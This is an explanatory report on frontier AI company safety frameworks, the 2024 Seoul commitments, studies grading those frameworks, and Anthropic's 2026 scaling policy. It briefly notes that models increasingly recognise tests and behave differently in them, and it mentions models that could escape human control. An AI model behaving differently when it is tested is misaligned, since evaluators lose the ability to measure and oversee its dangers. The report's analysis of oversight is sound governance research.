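# Company safety frameworks for frontier AI and a shared international baseline

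## Company safety frameworks and the idea of a shared baseline

A company safety framework is an AI developer's policy for looking for severe dangers in its models and responding to any it finds. The companies that publish these frameworks build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. By the end of 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research organisation that introduced the concept.

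Company safety frameworks are mostly voluntary, and each company writes its own and can change it. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework too. Because each company sets its own terms, governments, researchers and some of the companies have looked for a shared baseline of minimum requirements that apply to all covered developers, while leaving each free to be stricter.

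### The parts of a framework

Frameworks use different terms but mostly follow the same steps. Suppose a company wants to know whether its newly trained model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

Before testing a model, the company has to decide which dangers its framework covers. Most harms from AI fall outside it, and ordinary company policies deal with them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described the usual criteria in a 2025 report on how its members set thresholds. The model must increase the danger beyond what existing tools such as search engines do. The harm must be very large, there must be a credible path to it, and it must come too fast to stop or be hard to reverse. Biological weapons fit these criteria well, and eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison cover them in some form.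 Nearly as many cover cyberattacks. Many also cover models that could automate AI research or escape human control.

Staff and outside specialists then work out how an attack might unfold and where a model would help the attacker, and they use this threat modelling to decide what to test. Asking volunteers to build a real weapon with the model's help could break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, so evaluators use substitute tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes the main ones. In some, the model answers expert questions. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, beat 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet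 on a harmless task that requires skills similar to those for building a weapon, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

Early uplift studies found small effects or none, but they had few participants, and newer models soon overtook the ones they tested. A later study found that models without safeguards gave substantial help. Tests can also miss a model's abilities. Evaluators may not try hard enough to draw them out, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff try to leave a margin for error by setting an alert threshold below the dangerous level, so that a warning comes before a model can reach that level between rounds of testing.

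In a safety framework, a capability threshold is the level of model ability considered dangerous enough to call for stronger safeguards. The wordings that METR and the Frontier Model Forum collected in 2025 show that companies set this threshold at different levels, even when they share a concern about what a novice could do with a model.

| Company | Who receives help | What the help must amount to | Compared with |
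|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic (version 2.2, since replaced) | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it | A fixed 2023 reference point |
| Google | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
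| Microsoft ("Critical") | A low-skilled actor | Significantly lower barriers to making and delivering a known weapon | Tools available now, including downloadable models |

Google defines expected harm as the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success. The last column matters because a model that adds a great deal to the tools of 2021 may add little to today's, so two companies testing an identical model could disagree about whether it had crossed the line. All four definitions use words rather than numbers. xAI does set a numerical limit. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That figure is easy to check, but it measures how often a model complies with forbidden requests, not how much it could teach a novice.

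In practice, companies have added safeguards before they had proof that a model needed them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied its stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model was over the threshold. OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent, and Google added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after an early warning. In 2026 OpenAI raised another concern, this time about hacking, when it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the higher of its two levels, in its coming model Astra. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, that the model did meet that threshold.

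If the company in the example also cannot rule out the danger, it needs two kinds of safeguards. Deployment safeguards make the model harder to misuse. They include training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for suspicious ones, closing accounts, and checking who the users are. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Someone who steals the weights can remove the refusals and run the model without the company monitoring its use.

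Deciding how much security a model needs takes judgement. For models that could help people make biological weapons, Google recommends a middling level, slightly above the second of the security levels defined by RAND, a US research institute, with extra protection against insiders and well-equipped criminal groups. Google reasons that a leak could do great damage because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, but that the actors who would gain most from a model's help mostly lack the resources to steal it.

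Before releasing a model, the company has to assess how much danger remains with the safeguards in place. This depends heavily on the release condition, meaning how people get the model. The company may give it to a few vetted laboratories, offer it to the public through an online service, or release its weights for download. An online service lets the company monitor use and withdraw the model. Downloadable weights allow neither, and users can remove the safeguards. Google's framework requires an internal review body to find the remaining risk acceptable before a model that has reached a threshold goes to outside users. For its main thresholds, Google also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for the proposed use.

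"Acceptable" and "enough" refer to the company's risk tolerance, the most risk it will take, stated as a likelihood and a severity of harm. A complete statement, with made-up numbers, might be "less than a one in a million chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people." Frameworks rarely contain one. Bengio and colleagues note that the nuclear and aviation industries use explicit numerical limits, whereas AI frameworks typically do not, and that there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. One reason frameworks lack numerical limits is that nuclear engineers can estimate risk from past component failures, but there are no past AI-assisted pandemics from which to estimate a rate.

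Many companies judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what already exists, including rivals' models. If a novice can get equally good instructions from a model already on the market, then by this measure releasing another does little harm. This reasoning is sound for a single release, and it spares a company from holding back a product to no effect. Over many releases, however, it allows what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep," in which each model adds a little to the total risk and the next company takes the new total as its starting point. Fifteen releases that each raise the risk by 5% will together double it, even if no single release looks reckless. A fixed reference point avoids this, but it can put a cautious company at a disadvantage when competitors are less careful.

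The last part of a framework, checking that the company follows it, is also the least developed. In the example so far, one company has chosen the danger, designed the test, set the threshold, picked the safeguards and approved the release. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contain some provision for accountability, but much of it is internal. As of early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks, and no standardised audits. Some companies have since given outsiders more access. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, outside testers who have access much like an employee's. Anthropic made that commitment on its own, and it does not bind anyone else.

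### A minimum beneath the frameworks

If five companies block dangerous requests and a sixth sells an equally capable model that answers them, the novice in the example will use the sixth company's model, and the other five companies' safeguards will protect very few people. Google acknowledges in its framework that its safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Safeguards also take money and time, which gives each company a reason to do less when its rivals do. A baseline is meant to address both problems by setting a minimum that every covered developer must meet.

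A shared baseline sets a minimum, whereas a uniform rule would require every developer to do the same thing. Google, for example, presents its security recommendations as the least that the whole field should apply to models at each threshold, and adds that its own security may often exceed them. A uniform rule would be simpler to check, but it would fit badly where companies release their models in different ways, since a company that publishes its weights cannot close the account of someone who has downloaded them. It would also prevent a company from adding a stronger safeguard before the others had agreed to it. A minimum leaves companies that freedom, but makes safeguards somewhat uneven across the field. A company that used to do more may also settle at the minimum once it can cite the minimum as proof of good conduct.

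(Developers also use "baseline" in another sense, for the reference point in a risk comparison, such as OpenAI's tools of 2021. From here on the word means only a shared minimum.)

A baseline can take four forms. The lightest is a joint pledge, in which companies publicly promise the same things. Sixteen developers did so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and seventeen Chinese companies made their own pledges that December. A pledge is quick to make, and companies in different countries can join without any government's consent. But each signatory interprets the words for itself, and Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

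An industry standard is more exact. It is a technical document, usually written by an association or a standards body, that could specify how many people an uplift study needs or how a company should protect its weights. Adoption is voluntary, though companies have more reason to adopt a standard if customers, insurers or regulators start to insist on it. Existing guidance is less specific. Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* recommends that a company define clear thresholds, explain them and describe its tests, but leaves the company to choose the thresholds. Some developers now want more than that. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that laboratories would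 agree on limits to how capable their systems become and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

A national or regional law binds companies whether they agree or not, and it can affect companies well beyond the territory that passed it. A developer in California or Beijing that wants European customers has to meet the European Union's AI Act, and may then find it cheaper to follow the same procedures everywhere. But lawmakers have so far required companies to have thresholds without deciding where those thresholds should be. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds. Under the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, companies define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Two companies could comply with either document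 while defining the dangerous novice quite differently.

An agreement between states could in principle have the widest reach, because it could include countries whose companies have signed no pledge and do little business in Europe or California. Amodei, for instance, wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. But such agreements are slow, and a government that signs one still has to apply it to its own companies, normally through a law. Many are also only declarations of intent. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, for example, governments recognised particular safety risks in frontier AI but set no threshold that developers had to observe.

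The name of an arrangement is therefore a poor guide to how much it would change for the model in the example. Three other features distinguish arrangements better. The first is what all developers share, which might be only the duty to publish a framework, or might also include the threshold for helping a novice, the safeguards required above it and the risk that may remain. The second is who verifies compliance. The company may report on itself, or an external evaluator or a government agency may test the model and inspect the safeguards. The third is what happens to a company that falls short. If it releases the model without the safeguards, it may face only criticism, or it may lose its membership of an industry body, pay a fine or have to take the model off the market.

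## The Seoul commitments and the frameworks written under them

Most of today's frameworks began with a joint pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced it on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were the only large developers with frameworks. Sixteen organisations signed, nine of them American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi.

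Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. They were the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, and they brought the total to twenty. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, were not among the twenty.

Companies that signed the pledge committed to publish a framework on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This was the only commitment with a fixed date. The rest of the pledge describes what the framework should contain and how the company should act on it.

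### The eight promises

The full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered promises. It specifies procedure fairly exactly but leaves most of the substance to each signer.

Under promise I, a signer must assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before deployment. It has to assess them before and during training only "as appropriate", and the same qualifier applies to considering test results from outside evaluators or its home government. A company whose new model might help a novice make a biological weapon therefore has to check for that risk before release, but it can do all the checking itself.

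Under Promise II, each signer sets thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, checks whether a model has passed them, and monitors how close it is. The signer should explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It should also take advice from trusted parties, including its home government where appropriate. The text sets no thresholds itself and leaves open what a threshold measures. A signer may define one by a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use it. Several participants in a discussion written up in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI insights from the AI Action Summit* pointed out that thresholds of different kinds are hard to compare.

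Under promise III, a signer describes how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within its thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights. Under promise IV, if a model reaches a threshold, the signer may continue developing and deploying it only if the signer judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve that, the signer commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

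Promises II and IV are hard to reconcile when a company defines its thresholds by capability, as most did. Safeguards don't reduce a model's underlying capability, so a model that has crossed a capability threshold stays above it, and the company needs some other measure of whether the remaining risk is low enough. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, allows the release of a model with "High" capability once the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized," a judgment OpenAI makes itself.

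Promise IV also has no exception for competition. Read literally, it means that a signer that cannot make its model safe enough has to stop, even if a rival is about to release a more dangerous one.

Under the other promises, signers will keep improving their ability to carry out promises I to IV, take account of emerging international standards (V), and assign staff and resources to the work (VI). They will publish how they are carrying out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit (VII). If details are too sensitive to publish, signers should still share them with trusted parties such as their home governments. They will also explain "how, if at all," outsiders help assess their models' risks, the adequacy of their frameworks and their compliance with those frameworks (VIII), so a company could satisfy this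 promise by stating that no outsiders are involved.

An introductory passage adds general good practices, without deadlines. For example, signers will reward outsiders who report weaknesses, try to break their own models' safeguards, work towards sharing information and help users recognise AI-generated audio and video.

The commitments apply only to frontier AI, defined as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A signatory that has fallen behind could therefore argue that none of its models is covered, and a model that was covered in 2024 may no longer be, even though it is no less dangerous.

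The signers also reserved the right to change how they meet the commitments, provided they publicly explain the changes and the reasons. This clearly allows a company to revise its framework as the science improves. It is less clear whether a company may drop the promise to stop, because the text permits changes in how signers meet the commitments but does not mention abandoning one. The two governments gave nobody the job of settling such questions or checking compliance, and the text contains no penalty.

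### Who published a framework

In March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The xAI framework was still a draft, which the company replaced in August. In December the number of published frameworks was still twelve.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list of the published documents, names six signers that had not published a safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The six include all three Chinese signers and Mistral, the only signer from the European Union. METR puts IBM and Samsung between these six and the signers that had published one. IBM summarised its existing AI governance without setting out a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a safety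 framework for AI that runs on its devices. On METR's reading, the other twelve of the twenty signers published the framework they had promised, which was the only commitment with a deadline.

Little had changed by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, covered nine companies and found frameworks at five: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. All five had updated theirs as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. Mistral and Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, still had none more than two years after signing. Both let users download the weights of many of their models, so a written policy on what they test before release would be especially useful.

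### What the frameworks contain

METR also recorded which common elements each framework contains. In its December 2025 count, nine of the twelve had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, eight had conditions for halting development, and all twelve had some provision for accountability. The missing elements differ from company to company.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Accountability |
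|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | Yes |
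| Cohere | No | No | No | Yes |

Only six companies, half of those with frameworks and fewer than a third of the signers, had thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development, which is roughly what promises II and IV describe. Cohere is the clearest example of a company that published a framework on time but left out the central parts. Its framework focuses on risks to its business customers, such as malware, insecure code and illegally discriminatory outputs.

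Some frameworks improved during 2025. Between METR's March and December counts, xAI added conditions for halting deployment, Nvidia added conditions for halting development, and both added accountability measures. Companies also changed which dangers they cover. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, while OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories.

METR's tally shows whether a framework contains an element, so a firm commitment and a vague one count equally. xAI's framework is counted as having thresholds because it discusses thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". OpenAI's first framework allowed it to deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards scored "medium" or lower, and to continue developing one only if that risk scored "high" or lower. The second version replaced those scores with the requirement that risks be sufficiently minimised.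 Both versions contain conditions for halting, so the revision didn't affect the count, but an outsider could have checked a release against the first rule much more easily than against the second.

### How strong the promises are

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, tried to measure how much the frameworks commit companies to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the same twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the paper gives a score, quotations from the framework, the reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, so readers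 can see the basis for each score.

The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since the criteria come from industries with decades of practice.

They then calculated that a company copying the highest-scoring commitment among the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This shows that much of the shortfall does not come from missing science, since at least one developer has already put each of these commitments in writing. A company at 18% therefore cannot easily argue that nobody could make them. Anyone designing a baseline could raise most frameworks' scores a long way using existing text.

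The figure is weaker evidence that one company could do everything at once. Commitments that are manageable one at a time may be hard to meet together, and a company might accept strict governance because it had kept its thresholds loose. Taking the highest of twelve marks on each of 65 criteria also picks up any marks that were too generous, so the true ceiling may be slightly lower. Even 54% is far from full marks, and reaching them would require commitments that no company in the study had made in full.

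Companies could improve more by copying one another in governance than in risk analysis and evaluation. The imaginary company scores 75% in governance and the median company 20%, compared with 39% and 17% in risk analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers can borrow governance practices from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risk are still being worked out.

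Risk tolerance is one of the weakest areas. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Promise II, which is central to the Seoul pledge, asks signers to identify the point at which risk becomes intolerable.

Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for new kinds of risk. Their frameworks concentrate on known categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and have no process for identifying others. Companies may do more in practice than their frameworks promise. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) noted that Anthropic's policy at the time specified no measures for finding new areas of risk before release, although the company's adversarial testing and rewards for reporting flaws could find some. For models that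 might escape human control, Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks described research directions rather than safeguards.

Internal checks on decisions were also weak. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero, and only Anthropic, with 75%, described such a role in detail. These scores are compatible with METR's finding that all twelve frameworks included accountability measures, because a company can promise a review committee or a public report without giving anyone outside the product side of the business the power to object. Stelling and colleagues also found that many companies used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision. They concluded that the frameworks are currently more useful for helping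 companies develop their own practice than for helping others hold them to account.

The study has limits, several of which it acknowledges. It grades documents rather than conduct, so a company could score well for a policy it ignores, or poorly despite careful work it never promised to do. The criteria focus more on whether a commitment is present than on how good it is, and scoring involves judgement. The study is also out of date on some companies because it predates the 2026 revisions, including Google's new version in April, Meta's second framework, and Anthropic's rewritten policy, which replaced some binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry.

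### More recent grades

The *AI Safety Index* of July 2026 covers those changes. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators, four of which concern safety frameworks. Seven outside experts in AI and governance assigned grades from A to F, though not every expert graded every subject. The table compares the grades for frameworks with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published seven months earlier.

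| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Had a framework in June 2026 | Framework grade, December 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (as Google) | Yes | C+ | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ | C- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D+ | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | No | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | F | D- |
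| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Not graded | F |

Signing the pledge makes little visible difference by itself. Z.ai, which signed, has the same grade as Alibaba, which did not. The reviewers attributed both ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own safety leadership. One reviewer dismissed the commitments signed by companies without frameworks as "generic".

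Anthropic's grade rose even though it gave up its promise to pause unilaterally in the same period. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the reviewers also credited the framework's detailed definitions and threat modelling, a named officer responsible for the policy, and outside review of the company's risk reports. A framework can become more thorough while its most demanding promise becomes weaker, and a single letter grade combines the two. Small changes in grades between editions mean little in any case, because the reviewers chose their own weights, their individual grades are confidential, and the panel gained a new member.

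The reviewers' complaints about governance closely match SaferAI's. They noted that OpenAI's leadership can override its internal safety advisory group, that Google DeepMind has no clear decision-maker and no audit, that Meta's board has no power over deployment, and that xAI has no defined authority or oversight body. This agreement is less independent than it appears, because the index uses SaferAI's indicators for frameworks and drew on its evidence, although the expert panel did the scoring. The Future of Life Institute is also an advocate with strong views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that its chair, Max Tegmark, described AI companies as "sprinting toward a cliff" when the institute released the index. This is a reason to rely more on the index's specific findings, which readers can check against the companies' documents,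 than on its letter grades.

### Kept and broken promises

Grading the documents does not show whether companies do what they promised. The evidence on their conduct is patchy, and much of it comes from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify their claims and has to assume official reports are true.

Doubts about voluntary pledges predate Seoul. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. About six months later, three of them had yet to give the British government's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. At Seoul, signers agreed to consider outside evaluations as appropriate, which is a weaker promise than the one the three companies had yet to keep.

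The larger developers have a better record on monitoring thresholds. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had improved enough at assisting cyberattacks to pass the company's early-warning level, as Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* recounts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also each added safeguards when they could not rule out that a model was dangerous. In these cases the companies roughly followed the sequence in promises I to IV, publicly and without a regulator compelling them. But the safeguards let them release their models, so these cases are weak evidence of what a company would do if complying meant giving up a product.

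Testing is more uneven. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that no company had run uplift studies on the flagship models covered by the 2026 index, and almost none had genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Developers often paid the outsiders who did test their models, or did not disclose whether those testers were free to publish.

OpenAI reported that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. Whether that breaks promise I depends on the meaning of "deployment", which the Seoul text does not define. The definition matters because a model in wide internal use can already write code, run experiments and access company systems. Testing it just before public release is too late to prevent any harm it might do during that period.

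It is similarly hard to judge whether companies are keeping their promise to share information with governments. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. Under its framework, Google aims to inform the authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses a serious public risk that the company has not reduced. Neither position clearly violates promise VII, which leaves signers much room to decide what is appropriate. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed, through the Frontier Model Forum, to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had shared such information, but it did not disclose which companies had done so or what kind of incidents were involved.

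Signers have a mixed record on explaining their revisions. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell a reasonable adjustment from a weakening of commitments without a log of changes. This comes close to breaking the Seoul commitments, which allowed signers to change course but required them to explain why.

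The commitments to pause have changed most. The 2026 index lists four companies that have weakened or voided theirs: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour, and Anthropic has moved from a commitment to pause unilaterally towards considering a pause that depends on what rivals do. The reviewers judge that Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta has also moved backwards. All four are among the six companies that METR counts as having thresholds and both kinds of halting condition. The index does not cover the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

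Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a member of the panel, goes further. In the Future of Life Institute's summary of the index, he accuses companies of planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The index's findings support a narrower charge, that these companies no longer firmly promise to hold back on their own. That is a serious departure from promise IV, which made no exception for what rivals do. But weakening the promise is not the same as breaking it, which would require a company to continue with a model whose remaining risk it considered intolerable. Because the company sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the result, outsiders could rarely prove that it had done so.

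A signer that falls short faces criticism and a poor grade, and may find it harder to recruit safety-minded staff. Mistral and Z.ai have gone without a framework since 2024, and the Seoul commitments do not stop them from selling their models. The table lists the main provisions and what a firmer baseline would need to add.

| Subject | What the voluntary commitments have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
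| Coverage | Twenty signers from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia | DeepSeek and Alibaba, and full frameworks from eight signers on METR's list |
| Thresholds | A promise to set, explain and monitor them | A common level, or an agreed unit for comparing them |
| Risk tolerance | A promise to identify "intolerable" risk | A stated likelihood and severity of harm |
| Halting | A promise to stop if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold, with no exception for rivals | An outside judge of when to stop, and continued firm support from four leading signers |
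| Testing | Risk assessment before deployment | Required methods, a definition of deployment, and mandatory outside testing |
| Verification | A promise to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Independent audits, or a body responsible for checking compliance |
| Revisions | A promise to publish changes and the reasons for them | A minimum that revised frameworks must still meet |
| Consequences | Public criticism and comparison with other companies | Any penalty for publishing late, publishing nothing or ignoring a framework |

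## Anthropic's 2026 safety policy

Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has been the clearest example of a company safety framework with two layers. The first lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do. The second lists what Anthropic believes the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, which it does not promise to do alone. Before that change, Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not make its models safe enough.

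### The pause commitment and its escape clause

Anthropic's 2023 policy required a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), for each level of model capability. The policy spelled out ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, because the models that would need them were several generations away. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment. Anthropic described the policy as a public promise not to build or release models capable of causing a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

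*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how an exception in a footnote grew. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, set a much lower bar. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was on course to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

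The pause commitment therefore depended, at least in principle, on what rivals did. Many readers took it to be binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

The rules led Anthropic to develop classifiers that screen what goes into a model and what comes out. It built them to meet ASL-3, which mainly concerns attackers with modest resources who want chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and later judged that it had done so at a reasonable cost.

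### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

When Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0 on 24 February, it said one reason for the revision was that capability thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish. Anthropic had added safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty about whether its own models were dangerous weakened its case for asking competitors and governments to act.

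Anthropic also expected the later safeguards to be far harder to build. RAND describes its own security level 5, which should stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Governments had moved slowly on safety. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought that would defeat their purpose.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mainly argues that reducing risk takes collective action, because the total risk depends on every developer. If one company pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. This argument assumes that Anthropic does more good by working at the frontier than it does harm by adding to the competition there, an assumption its strongest critics dispute.

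Williams and Freund mention another reason, which doesn't depend on that assumption. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

Version 3.0 also introduced two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain whether the benefits justify that danger. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint directors, must also approve the report.

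Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on a policy page updated on 2 December. Under revisions made since February, the trust can request an external review of a Risk Report and approves the choice of reviewers. Version 3.4 narrowed internal access to the full report, which all staff with regular clearance could previously read. Anthropic must now show it to at least 200 employees.

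### Two rows of the table

The policy's central table covers four dangers. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for the industry on two of them: help with known chemical or biological weapons, and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. It does not state that expectation for the other two, novel weapons and automated research, where its own plans differ most from its recommendations.

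| | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need | Models can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or automation drives a doubling in the pace of AI progress |
| Anthropic's plan | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, better internal attacks on its own safeguards, externally reviewed reports |
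| Recommendation for the industry | A strong argument that even well-resourced attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | A strong argument covering outside users and thieves, including top-tier states, the company's own insiders, and the models themselves |
| Likely security level | Roughly RAND level 4 | Roughly RAND level 4 |

A model crosses the weapons threshold if it can take the place of a world-leading specialist on a team trying to make a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19. The team might have, for example, millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from leading universities, but it would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred such specialists to make the weapon.

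Anthropic designed ASL-3 against people with modest resources. In this row, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against a much better equipped opponent, but it recommends that companies show their protections would stop such an opponent. Anthropic's old policy required RAND's level 4, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by states, for its later safety levels. Level 4 now appears only in the recommendations.

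The automated research threshold measures the speed of progress. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and also become three times as efficient with it. Together, these give a ninefold improvement each year. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which is an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). To meet the threshold, the rate of progress must be more than double both the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI and the rate it would otherwise expect. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the change, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

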